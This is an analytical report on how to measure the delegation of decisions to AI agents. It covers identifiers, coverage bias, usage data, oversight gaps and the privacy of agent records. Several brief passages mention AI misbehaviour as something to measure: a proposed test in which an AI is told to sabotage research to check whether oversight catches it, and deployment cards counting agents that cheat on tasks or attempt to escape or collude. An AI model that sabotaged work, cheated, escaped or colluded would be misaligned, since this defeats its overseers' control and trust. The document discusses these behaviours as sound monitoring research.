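| What to count | Number | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| All rejections | 100,000 | Employers |
| Rejections by agents | 60,000 | Deployers |
| Agent rejections that a person approved first | 15,000 | Deployers |
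| Agent rejections that the employer could still reverse a week later | 20,000 | Employers |
| Agent rejections that came from the most-used model | 45,000 | Deployers and model developers |

Agents made 60% of these decisions, and 45% of all rejections came from an agent without anyone's prior approval.

Agent records would mainly supply the number of rejections by agents and, with luck, the number that a person approved. The total number of rejections has to come from employers, because a recruiter who turns someone down by hand leaves no agent record. Without that total, the official can't tell growth in delegation from growth in hiring. If twice as many people applied for jobs, and agents and recruiters each rejected twice as many, the rejections in the agents' logs would rise from 60,000 to 120,000, but the agents' share would still be 60%.

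Reversibility is harder to record because it changes after the decision is made. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant until somebody else gets the job. Even if employers could undo most individual rejections, they might no longer have the staff to take the work back from the AI. A log of individual decisions would not show this.

Concentration matters because agents built on the same model can share its faults, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out. The official would need to know each agent's model as well as its vendor, since ten vendors may all build on one model. Hadfield and colleagues' "bill of materials" would list the model. In the example, one model is behind 75% of the agents' rejections. If ten models were behind 10% each, the city would have delegated just as much, but a fault in one model would affect far fewer people.

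### Metrics for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, propose a much wider set of measurements, covering the economy, culture and politics. They offer these as ideas to investigate and do not define how to calculate them. Agent records could help with some:

| Proposed metric | Could agent records supply it? |
|---|---|
| Scale of unsupervised AI spending | Largely, if payment records show whether a person approved |
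| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | In part |
| AI's share of GDP | No, since records count acts and not the value they add |
| Share of widely consumed content made by people or by AI | Only where agents publish it themselves |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | No |
| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security | In part, if public bodies keep records and release them |
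| Complexity of legislation, and how well democratic mechanisms work | No |

The records are best suited to measuring unsupervised spending. A payment has an amount and a date, a delegation token can identify the agent and its principal, and an approval record can show whether anyone approved the purchase, so an official could add up the payments that nobody approved.

Major corporate decisions are much harder to count. A board might close a factory because an AI system recommended it, but the minutes would show that the directors voted. Someone would have to judge whether the AI "mainly" made that decision. Such decisions are also few and unlike one another, so a percentage of them would mean less than a percentage of rejected applications.

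Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of GDP counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. In the United States, labour's share has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to notice. National statistics could show such a fall without agent identifiers, but they would not show which decisions agents had taken over.

### A count that already exists

The European Union already compiles a similar total for one class of decisions. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* a report of each decision to remove or restrict content. In September 2026, the database's front page showed 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over 180 days, 43% of them (about 1.6 billion) fully automated. Much of the software is probably too simple to count as an agent, but an official counting agents' decisions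 would need the same basic information.

Platforms label each decision as "not", "partially" or "fully" automated, but they interpret these labels differently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million records that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions as fully automated, although their separate transparency reports described extensive automated moderation.

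*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023), an earlier study of the database's first hundred days, suggests a reason. It notes that Meta, which owns both platforms, uses human reviewers to assess the accuracy of its automated systems. Meta may have counted this as human involvement. The researchers would not, because no person takes part in the moderation action itself. The same dispute would arise over a hiring agent if an officer checked a sample of its work once a week.

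This disagreement matters because Facebook and Instagram submitted about 237 million of the 630 million records. If Meta relabelled all of its records as fully automated, the automated share across the eight platforms would rise by almost 38 percentage points, even if no platform changed how it moderates.

Some platforms also report inconsistent totals. LinkedIn's transparency report lists about 4 million decisions it took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but the database contains about 150,000. For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the two figures are within 10% of each other, so consistent reporting is possible.

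These discrepancies were discovered only because platforms must report the same activity twice. New European Commission rules had already given the reports and the database matching categories, which made such checks easier, but some platforms' totals still differed. Deployers and service providers could check each other's totals in a similar way, but only for acts that both can see.

### Agents that pass as people

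The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to report, whereas most schemes for agent identifiers are voluntary. Many agents will therefore have no identifier, especially those that people run on their own machines. But in 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them.

The effect on a total is easy to calculate. Let A be the number of decisions by agents and H the number by people. Coverage, q, is the share of agent decisions that carry an identifier or leave a usable record. If all the others pass as human, the observed share of agent decisions, s, is:

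s = qA / (A + H)

The true share is A / (A + H), so the observed share is the true share multiplied by coverage. Some invented figures show what can go wrong:

| Situation | A | H | q | Observed share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| More agents carry identifiers | 60 | 40 | 0.8 | 48% | 60% |
| Agents do more, but fewer carry identifiers | 70 | 30 | 0.4 | 28% | 70% |

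When coverage rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the observed share rises from 30% to 48%, although agents make the same number of decisions. When agents take over ten more decisions and coverage drops to 0.4, the observed share falls to 28%. A government that relied on the observed share would conclude that delegation was shrinking.

An official who knew the coverage could divide the observed share by it to get the true share, but officials would usually have only a rough idea of the coverage. If it is between 0.4 and 0.8, an observed share of 30% could mean a true share of anything from 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8) to 75% (0.3 ÷ 0.4), so the official couldn't tell whether people or agents were making most of the decisions.

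The observed share is still useful as a minimum. If nobody mislabels human decisions as an agent's, the true share is at least 30%. A regulator who wanted to act once agents made a quarter of all decisions would already know enough to do so.

Trends need more care because coverage can change over time. If the observed share rises from 30% to 36%, an increase of a fifth, delegation has grown only if coverage rose by less than a fifth. Coverage could easily rise faster than that while a new identifier standard is spreading, which is also when governments would be most eager to see the first figures.

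Average coverage can also hide gaps among the most serious decisions. If agents make 50 routine decisions with coverage of 0.9 and 10 serious ones with coverage of 0.1, overall coverage is 0.77, even though nine of the ten serious decisions pass as human.

### One decision, three records

Missing identifiers make a total too low, but a total can also be too high when several companies record the same decision. When the hiring agent rejects an applicant, the recruitment-software company logs the decision, an outside screening service logs the score behind it, and the job board logs the applicant's new status. If 60 agent rejections leave three records each and 40 human rejections leave one each, agents account for 180 of the 220 records, or 82%, even though they made only 60% of the rejections.

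The trace identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would help, since all three companies would copy the same one into their records. But each identifier covers a whole task. If the agent sorts 400 applications under one trace identifier and rejects 370, an official who counted each trace once would count one rejection instead of 370. The official would have to count each combination of trace and applicant once, so the records would also need a code for the applicant, which would raise privacy problems.

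If one company's system drops the trace identifier, the same rejection appears under two traces and is counted twice. The total would be most inflated where companies' systems connect badly, so an official could mistake a badly connected industry for one that delegates a lot.

Platforms already have a similar problem when they count people. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and about 2 million foreign tourists a month. Google says in its report that privacy protections limit its ability to recognise one person on several devices, so it could count the same person more than once. But the figures cover signed-in users, who should be easier to recognise.

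### Separate channels for agents

Service providers could raise coverage by giving agents a separate way to connect. Chan, Wei and colleagues call this an agent channel, meaning anything that separates agents' traffic from other traffic to a service, such as an interface designed for agents or a reserved block of internet addresses. A home router does something similar when it puts visitors on a guest network.

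The job board could attract agents to its channel instead of trying to catch every one that uses the ordinary website. It might let agents download 1,000 CVs an hour through the channel but only 20 through the pages meant for people. Most operators would then choose the channel, and the job board could count what their agents did there. Chan, Wei and colleagues expressly leave diffuse impacts out of their scope, but they note that separate data on agents' transactions could help people understand the economic effects of large-scale agent activity.

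They also warned in 2025 that this approach might be time-sensitive. Agents then had trouble with websites designed for people, so a simpler interface was appealing. As agents get better at using ordinary pages, the channel's appeal will depend more on other advantages, such as higher limits. A site can also achieve much the same effect without building a separate channel, by restricting visitors who click faster than a person could.

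Software other than agents might use the channel too. Chan, Wei and colleagues don't think this matters much for safety rules, since a rule that slows the spread of malicious software would apply to more programs. It matters more for a count, because if ordinary scripts pass as agents, the observed share is no longer a reliable minimum.

Opening a channel would also disrupt the statistics it was meant to improve. If coverage rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the month it opened, the observed share would jump from 30% to 48%, as in the example above. The job board could count agents by both the old and new methods for a few months, so statisticians could estimate how much of the jump came from the channel.

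The job board's channel would also count CV downloads but not rejections, which happen on the deployer's systems. Channels work better for acts that a service provider carries out itself, such as payments and bookings.

### Delegating and still steering

Even an accurate count of delegated acts could measure the wrong thing, because people often hand over tasks without losing control of the outcome. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) compare AI-assisted oversight to high-level programming languages. A programmer who uses one leaves the detailed machine instructions to other software. A count of acts would classify almost all of that programmer's work as delegated, even though the program still does roughly what the programmer intended.

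In hiring, too, a retailer that sets clear criteria, checks its agent's work and overrules it when necessary may have more control over whom it employs than a competitor whose exhausted recruiters skim each CV for ten seconds. But if the two were ranked by the number of decisions made by agents, the retailer would appear to have given up more control.

Counts can also miss a loss of control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. If a recruiter accepts every recommendation from a hiring assistant, each rejection is formally a human decision, so the agents' share of these decisions is 0% even though the recruiter no longer influences who is rejected.

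Sienicki and Sienicki suggest scoring effective human agency from 0 to 1, but acknowledge that any score depends on judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A count of agent decisions does not measure people's influence or their means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that extends human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence.

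Some researchers try to measure control more directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. An official taking this approach would ask what the retailer could achieve if it changed its mind, such as whether it could still fill a vacancy without the agent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations on Claude.ai and grades them for signs of disempowerment, such as a user having difficulty functioning without AI. Both approaches are closer to what people worry about than counting acts. But the first requires the official to find out about things the retailer has never tried, and the second requires analysing what people tell a chatbot in private.

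As the objection says, a 60% share for agents does not mean people have lost 60% of their control, but the number of agent decisions still affects how much supervision people need to provide. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. If agents issue twice as many rejections and staff spend the same hours checking them, each check gets half as much time. To notice this, an official needs to know both the number of rejections and the hours spent checking them.

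Employers could also test whether their checks work by planting mistakes. If an employer slips ten clearly wrong recommendations into a recruiter's queue and the recruiter catches nine, the recruiter is probably still making the decisions. A recruiter who catches only one is mostly approving recommendations without checking them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a related test in which an AI company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and measures how often the company's oversight catches the attempt. Even good measurements wouldn't settle how much delegation is too much. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), metrics for the automation of AI research have the same problem.

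### Samples and surveys

An official could estimate the share of rejections made by agents without counting them all. Suppose investigators pick 400 of the city's rejections at random from employers' complete lists and find out whether an agent made each one. If the true share is 60%, their estimate will be within about five percentage points of it 95% of the time. This is far more precise than the range of 37.5% to 75% that came from the identifiers, even if the identifiers covered millions of decisions.

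Identifiers can reduce the number of checks a sample needs. In the starting example, 30 of every 100 rejections carry an agent's identifier, so only the other 70 are in doubt. If investigators spend all 400 checks on those and find that agents made 43% of them, the true share is about 30 + 0.43 × 70, or 60%. The margin of error shrinks to about 3.4 points. Without identifiers, the investigators would need about 800 checks for the same precision. Identifiers are useful for measuring delegation even when half of all agent decisions lack them, as long as somebody investigates the decisions without identifiers.

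Investigators could also assess control by finding out, for each decision in the sample, whether a person looked at it, for how long, and whether the employer could still undo it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues similarly suggest that AI companies take random samples of AI-generated work and record what human review each piece had, what defects it contained and when somebody found them.

Sampling requires a complete list of decisions to draw from and a legal right to investigate how they were made. An employer could still lie about who made a decision, though that would be riskier than leaving off an identifier. Rare but serious decisions need a separate sample, because 400 random rejections might include none of them.

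Surveys take less work than reviewing files. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would ask staff at AI companies whether AI proposed the options for important decisions, whether people adopted its recommendations without significant changes, and what oversight they exercised. A company could add these questions to the form people already fill in to approve a major decision. The answers would cover agents without identifiers if staff knew about them, but staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

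The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, have run four such surveys. The latest is the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The survey also found that three vendors accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

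About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. If they were a random sample, a result of 2% would be compatible with a true figure of about 0.2% to 7%. The survey also counts firms, so a bank whose agents make ten decisions a day has the same weight as one whose agents make a million. Results from different years may not be comparable either. In the 2024 survey, firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making (Lewis Silkin, 2024), but comparing a percentage of uses with a percentage of firms doesn't show a trend.

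Some firms may also have been guessing when asked how much their agents decide. In the 2026 survey, only 24% said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from other companies, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances.

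## What usage data show about delegation so far

Those financial firms relied on assurances from vendors, who can see some of what the firms had to guess. When a company hosts a model, every request to the model passes through the company's computers, so the company can count requests without a common identifier.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who holds which usage data. The host knows how much its customers use the model and could break this down by industry or region. The company that builds an application on the model, such as the recruitment-software company, knows more about what people do with it. When people run a downloadable model on their own hardware, the usage data are spread across many small operators and are hard to collect.

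Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is both a host and an application builder, and it has published more detailed figures than most.

### How long people leave a coding agent alone

Claude Code is Anthropic's own programming agent, so its researchers could follow whole sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures the length of each "turn", the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

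The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Turn length did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic says this suggests that people were not yet using all the autonomy that existing models could handle.

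Turn length is an imperfect measure of delegation, as the researchers acknowledge. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent with several sub-agents can do more in the same time, so people could delegate more work even as turns got shorter.

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve every action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

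That is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Everyone in the approval data had signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, and they may bring harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption shows that somebody was watching that turn, but the other 91% of turns could include some that a user followed closely and some that ran while the user was away.

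Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions would also have fallen if staff had stopped paying attention, so the count alone can't show why they fell.

### A million tool calls

Most businesses use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic knows much less about what these customers have built. For the same study, its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running code or sending an email) and had Claude classify each one from its context.

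Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that was about 8,000 calls in the sample. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex ones.

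Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Its researchers checked by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none, for example because an agent was moderating a message that somebody had written. The 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the calls. Total human review could be higher, because a customer's staff might check the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

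The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that rejects an applicant with a single call, which probably helps explain why software engineering is so prominent. The researchers could not always tell real actions from tests. They could not confirm that financial trades went through, and they believe many apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

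The biggest difficulty in analyzing the usage data was the lack of a reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions. Fifty calls that each reject an applicant might come from one agent or from fifty. An instance identifier, or a trace identifier like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, would make it possible to group them.

### Different questions, different percentages

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series on what people use Claude for. The September 2025 edition classed 77% of business uses of the API as automation, meaning roughly that the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. The figure was about 50% on Claude.ai, the chat service. Yet in the autonomy study five months later, 73% of tool calls on the API appeared to involve a person.

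The 77% and 73% figures can both be right because they measure different things. If a recruiter uses software to grade 400 CVs and then reads the grades, the grading is automated but the recruiter is still involved. One study would record this as delegation and the other as human involvement.

The January 2026 edition, *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026), again drew on usage data from Claude.ai and the API. Its full report considers what would remain of various jobs without the tasks people already bring to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket sales, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Workers in two occupations could therefore delegate the same number of tasks and be left with very different work.

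Anthropic has also let outside researchers pursue their own questions in a pilot (Anthropic, 2026). Three research groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford University lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted.

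The Stanford researchers' figure of "over half" is less alarming than it sounds next to the 0.8% of tool calls that looked irreversible, because they counted conversations and defined "consequential" to include much more than irreversible actions. Asking Claude for help with a legal problem counts as consequential, even if the person then decides what to do.

The outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only the totals for each category. Because they never saw the conversations, a badly worded question could miscategorize them without anyone noticing. The researchers tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but that collection contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data.

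### Counting agents from the outside

A company that handles web traffic can observe agents whatever model they run on. Cloudflare reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700% (cited by Hadfield and colleagues).

A rise of 1,700% means 18 times as many requests, which could take agents from 0.1% of traffic to 1.8%, or from 2% to 36%. Non-human traffic also includes search crawlers and simple scripts, which are not usually considered agents. Request counts are also a poor measure of decisions. The hiring agent might make 400 requests to fetch CVs and only one to submit all 370 rejections.

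GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, provides more specific evidence. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, examined the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and found that 17.8% carried a public sign of an agent, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The true share is probably higher, since people can delete that line. The result may also depend on the time of day, because the sample included only the latest pull requests.

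Amplifying also attributed 225.8 million contributions on public GitHub to particular agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. But it counted pull requests for one agent and the checkpoint saved after each prompt for another, so it warns against using the totals to rank agents.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

All these figures leave out the total amount of work, including what people still do themselves. A single organisation can at least try to estimate its own total, as Anthropic did in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

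Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, and ratings from its own models. Epoch AI has argued for a standard list of the tasks in AI research, modelled on O*NET, the American database of what people do in each occupation. A company could use such a list to sort its usage logs into tasks like writing the code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next.

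Work that AI "leads" in this sense still involves people. According to KSL, Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research.

The level of such an estimate depends on how the list divides up the work. If a list has ten equally weighted tasks and AI leads two of them, the estimate is 20%. If one of those two is "writing code" and it is split into three tasks, AI now leads four out of twelve, or 33%, though nobody has handed over any more work. The rise from 1% to 26% is stronger evidence than the 26% itself, as long as the scale and the rating model stayed the same.

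Counting code gives a much higher figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A researcher who decides what to test and has Claude write all the code would raise that percentage while still leading the work. Before these measures, the company relied more on asking people. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people, and also used data from Claude Code.

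Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 of its agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. It said it screens every action beforehand and that month blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. These figures give some idea of how much activity people would have to oversee, but they do not show how many harmful actions got past the screening.

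Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to study a related question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

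### Model deployment cards

In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that AI companies routinely publish such figures in "model deployment cards". Existing model cards mostly report tests done before a model's release. A deployment card would describe what the model did after release, for customers and inside the company that made it.

The part on customers might include misuse, incidents reported to the police, attempts to get around safeguards, and what people use the model for. The internal part might include the share of code that AI writes, how long agents can run alone, how often they cheat on tasks, and any attempts to escape or collude. Companies could publish a card after each financial quarter and reserve some information for auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues think that most of the data already exist and that the first company to publish a card would put pressure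 on the others.

Within three weeks, two companies had started on something similar. Anthropic said it would publish its new measures regularly, and KSL also reports that OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and released the first six. Neither is a full card, since Anthropic's three measures concern work inside the company and OpenAI's reports concern incidents.

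Even a full card might provide little information about control, because the suggested contents do not include how often a person approved an agent's action or how many actions someone could still reverse. Cards from different companies would also be hard to combine without common definitions.

### What people can notice without identifiers

The sources all show agents doing more. Claude Code's longest turns grew longer over most of the period Anthropic studied, and Cloudflare recorded a steep rise in agents' requests. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. These trends come from different kinds of data, so a quirk in one method is unlikely to explain them all. The evidence on whether people are losing control is more mixed, because experienced users approve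 fewer actions individually but interrupt more often.

Nobody can combine the numbers into a total, because each source counts something else:

| Data | Unit | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions | A turn | Other products, and most work outside software |
| Calls through Claude's API | A tool call | Which calls belong together, and checks people make later |
| Conversations with Claude | A conversation | What the person did with the answer |
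| Web traffic | A request | What the agent decided, and work that never reaches a website |
| Public code on GitHub | A pull request | Private projects, and agents that leave no mark |
| Research inside Anthropic | A share of the work | Every other organisation |

The same work can also appear in more than one dataset. If Claude Code looks something up on a website and then proposes a change on GitHub, its work could show up in Anthropic's sessions, Cloudflare's traffic and Amplifying's sample.

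Each company also can't track an agent's activity outside its own system. If the hiring agent runs on Claude, Anthropic might see a tool call that sets an applicant's status to "rejected". It would not see whether a recruiter reversed the decision the next day, or whether agents built on other companies' models had rejected the same person.

People can therefore already see some trends in delegation without a common identifier scheme. Agent activity is growing quickly, programmers adopted agents early, and one leading AI company's estimate of the share of work led by its model rose from almost nothing to a quarter in five months. Identifiers would not have produced that estimate, because somebody had to judge who was leading the work. The GitHub count does rely on identifiers of a sort, but they are labels that vendors chose to add.

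Most of these figures come from companies that chose to publish them, and Stein and colleagues warn that governments relying on goodwill will hear most from the companies most willing to talk. A host could perhaps discover from its own usage data that many employers screen CVs with its model. But nobody could use the sources above to link ten rejections that one applicant received from agents on ten different models.

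## What the records reveal about people, and how to limit it

Somebody trying to link one applicant's rejections by ten agents, each running on a different model, would have to follow that applicant through many companies' records. Anyone able to do that could also follow the applicant to a clinic's booking page or a union's website. In January 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues warned that if agents take over a wide variety of people's activities, information about the agents might amount to information about their users.

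### What a flight search can give away

Someone who looks for a flight by hand leaves a trail of visits to airline websites. Flanagan compares this with someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits their medical condition, stays within a budget, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of that instruction shows what the person wanted, what limits they faced and which decisions they were willing to leave to software.

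The airline needs very little of this. It may have to know that the traveller needs oxygen on board, but it doesn't need to know about the interview or the price limit. If it knew the traveller would pay £400, it would have less reason to offer the seat for £250.

Several of the schemes for identifying agents would still send information about aims with a request, for example in a signed statement of intent or a summary of the goal in a delegation token. Kühlewind and Birkholz, whose audit records connect each action to the request behind it, acknowledge that such records contain a lot of information about the user and the user's intent. This information is hard to leave out. With the unwanted business-class ticket, the auditor could find the mistake only because the records included the traveller's conditions.

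### Who could misuse the records

An identifier that stays the same from site to site can work like a tracking cookie, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out. Suppose the traveller's agent uses one identifier at the airline, a clinic and a job board. Each organisation has only its own log, but anyone who obtains all three can connect the traveller's illness to the job search. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also worry that advertisers and political campaigns could use such knowledge to influence a person's agent, which might be easier than persuading the person.

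The trace identifier in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design creates the same risk, and the labels sent with it also reveal roughly how big the task is, who took part earlier and how the participants divided the work. Companies already use similar data from their own systems to profile accounts.

Activity records can identify people even after their names are removed. In an example from He et al., an agent books appointments for only one household, so its activity identifies that household.

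A data breach can still reveal people's names. A thief who copies only the job board's log gets a list of identifiers, but one who also copies the deployer's table of identifiers and user accounts can look up the people behind them. Governments could demand the same table. Chan, Ezell and colleagues think that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of what they do passes through a deployer. A police force that wanted to know who was organising a strike might once have needed records from phone companies, printers and coach firms, but if the organiser had left all this to an agent, the records would be in one log.

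Whistleblowers are especially exposed because their employer may control the system that keeps the log. Suppose a recruiter at the retailer notices that the hiring agent rejects older applicants, and asks an agent at work to gather the figures and find out how to report them. The retailer might be able to read that request before the regulator receives a report.

The recruiter could use a personal agent instead, but the timing might still identify them. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that an entry in a transparency log shows that an interaction took place at a certain time, even if the entry contains only a hash. If the retailer learned that a complaint was filed at 21:14, and only one recruiter's account had downloaded the figures that evening, it could guess who had complained. Recruiters who understood this might decide not to complain.

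### Releasing fewer records with less in them

Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail in the records that someone receives and the number of records. The detail can range from totals, through records without names, to records that identify people. A party might receive every record, only those that match an approved search, or only specific records that it gives a compelling reason to see. Each party should get the minimum it needs for a legitimate purpose. For the hiring agent, the rules might look like this:

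| Purpose | Detail | Records released |
|---|---|---|
| Publish agents' share of all rejections | Totals | None |
| Check whether agents reject older applicants more often | Records without names | Those that match an approved search |
| Investigate one applicant's complaint | Identifiable records | That applicant's file, once an independent adjudicator agrees |

Records without names need the most care because they look safer than they are. A combination of details can still identify someone. For example, only one passenger on Friday's flight to Lisbon may have needed oxygen and had to be home by Saturday.

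Companies can also keep sensitive content out of shared records by including only a hash of it, as Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest. But a plain hash gives little protection when the content is easy to guess. If an entry can only be "rejected" or "shortlisted", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long, secret random number before hashing prevents this. Kühlewind and Birkholz would also let companies encrypt some labels so that only a named auditor can read them.

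### A different identifier for each service

Hadfield and colleagues propose pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which would stop services from matching their records. The traveller's agent might be k7f2 to the airline and 9qd4 to the clinic (invented identifiers), so the two would find nothing in common if they compared their lists.

If the agent cheated the airline, the airline could take the agent's identifier, k7f2, to the registry, which can trace it to the traveller. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that the sensitive information, including the link between identifier and principal, could be held in escrow. A neutral third party would store it and disclose all or part of it only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm.

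Different identifiers help only if nothing else in the requests is the same. The airline and the clinic could still link the requests by a shared email address, payment card or trace identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that when a request leaves a company, the company could replace the list of earlier participants with a code that only it can translate. This protects the participants, but an auditor then depends on that company to translate the code.

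The registry could also build up a history of the agent's visits to different services, which no single service has, if the airline and the clinic asked it to confirm the agent's identifier at every visit. It could avoid this by issuing signed certificates that services check for themselves, but the services would then need another way to find out which identifiers had been revoked. Anyone who broke into the registry, or had the power to give it orders, could undo the separation completely.

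### Splitting the link between two agencies

China's national identity layer for agents avoids putting the whole link in one place. He and colleagues, who helped build it, call the method split-knowledge binding. When a person proves their identity, the Ministry of Public Security creates a reference number for that person and sends it to the State Information Center without the name. The ministry would give any other organisation a different number for the same person. After that, the information is divided as follows:

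| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and legal identity | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | Reference number and the person's agents | The person's identity |
| National internet registry | Agents' addresses | Any link to a person |
| A service the agent uses | The agent's address and proof that a verified principal exists | Reference number and identity |

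To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. Only that authority sees both answers. A thief or corrupt official with access to one database would find either people or agents, but couldn't tell which agent belongs to whom. Businesses can't identify anyone, even by pooling all their data. Fraud victims can't either, and have to persuade the authorities to start a trace.

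As He and colleagues say, this protects well against companies and thieves but poorly against the state, to which both agencies belong. The law restricts disclosure, but no technical control would block an improper order. The system doesn't notify people when the authorities trace them. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently match the two logs to review a complete trace.

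The agent's address is also public and the same everywhere, so services can compare records to build a profile of the agent. Pairwise identifiers, which differ for each service, are meant to prevent this.

Cryptography could make the split harder to override. Suppose the number that unlocks a person's name is 17. Somebody draws the line y = 17 + 5x and gives one point on it to each of three institutions: 22 at x = 1, 27 at x = 2 and 32 at x = 3. Any two institutions can reconstruct the line and find 17 at x = 0, but one institution can't, because a line through a single point could have any value at x = 0. (Real schemes use remainders and far larger numbers.) If the ministry, a court and an independent ombudsman each held one point, the ministry could not unlock the name alone.

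He and colleagues concede that such schemes resist abuse better than their own. They object that managing the keys for a whole country would be difficult and that the state would probably appoint all the institutions anyway. They conclude that nobody should deploy identity escrow where courts can't credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing, but they decline to judge whether China's courts can.

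### Summaries that leave out the conversations

People who only want to measure delegation don't need anyone's name, and may not need to read the records at all. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It protects privacy in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
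2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or user accounts.
3. A model writes a description of each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

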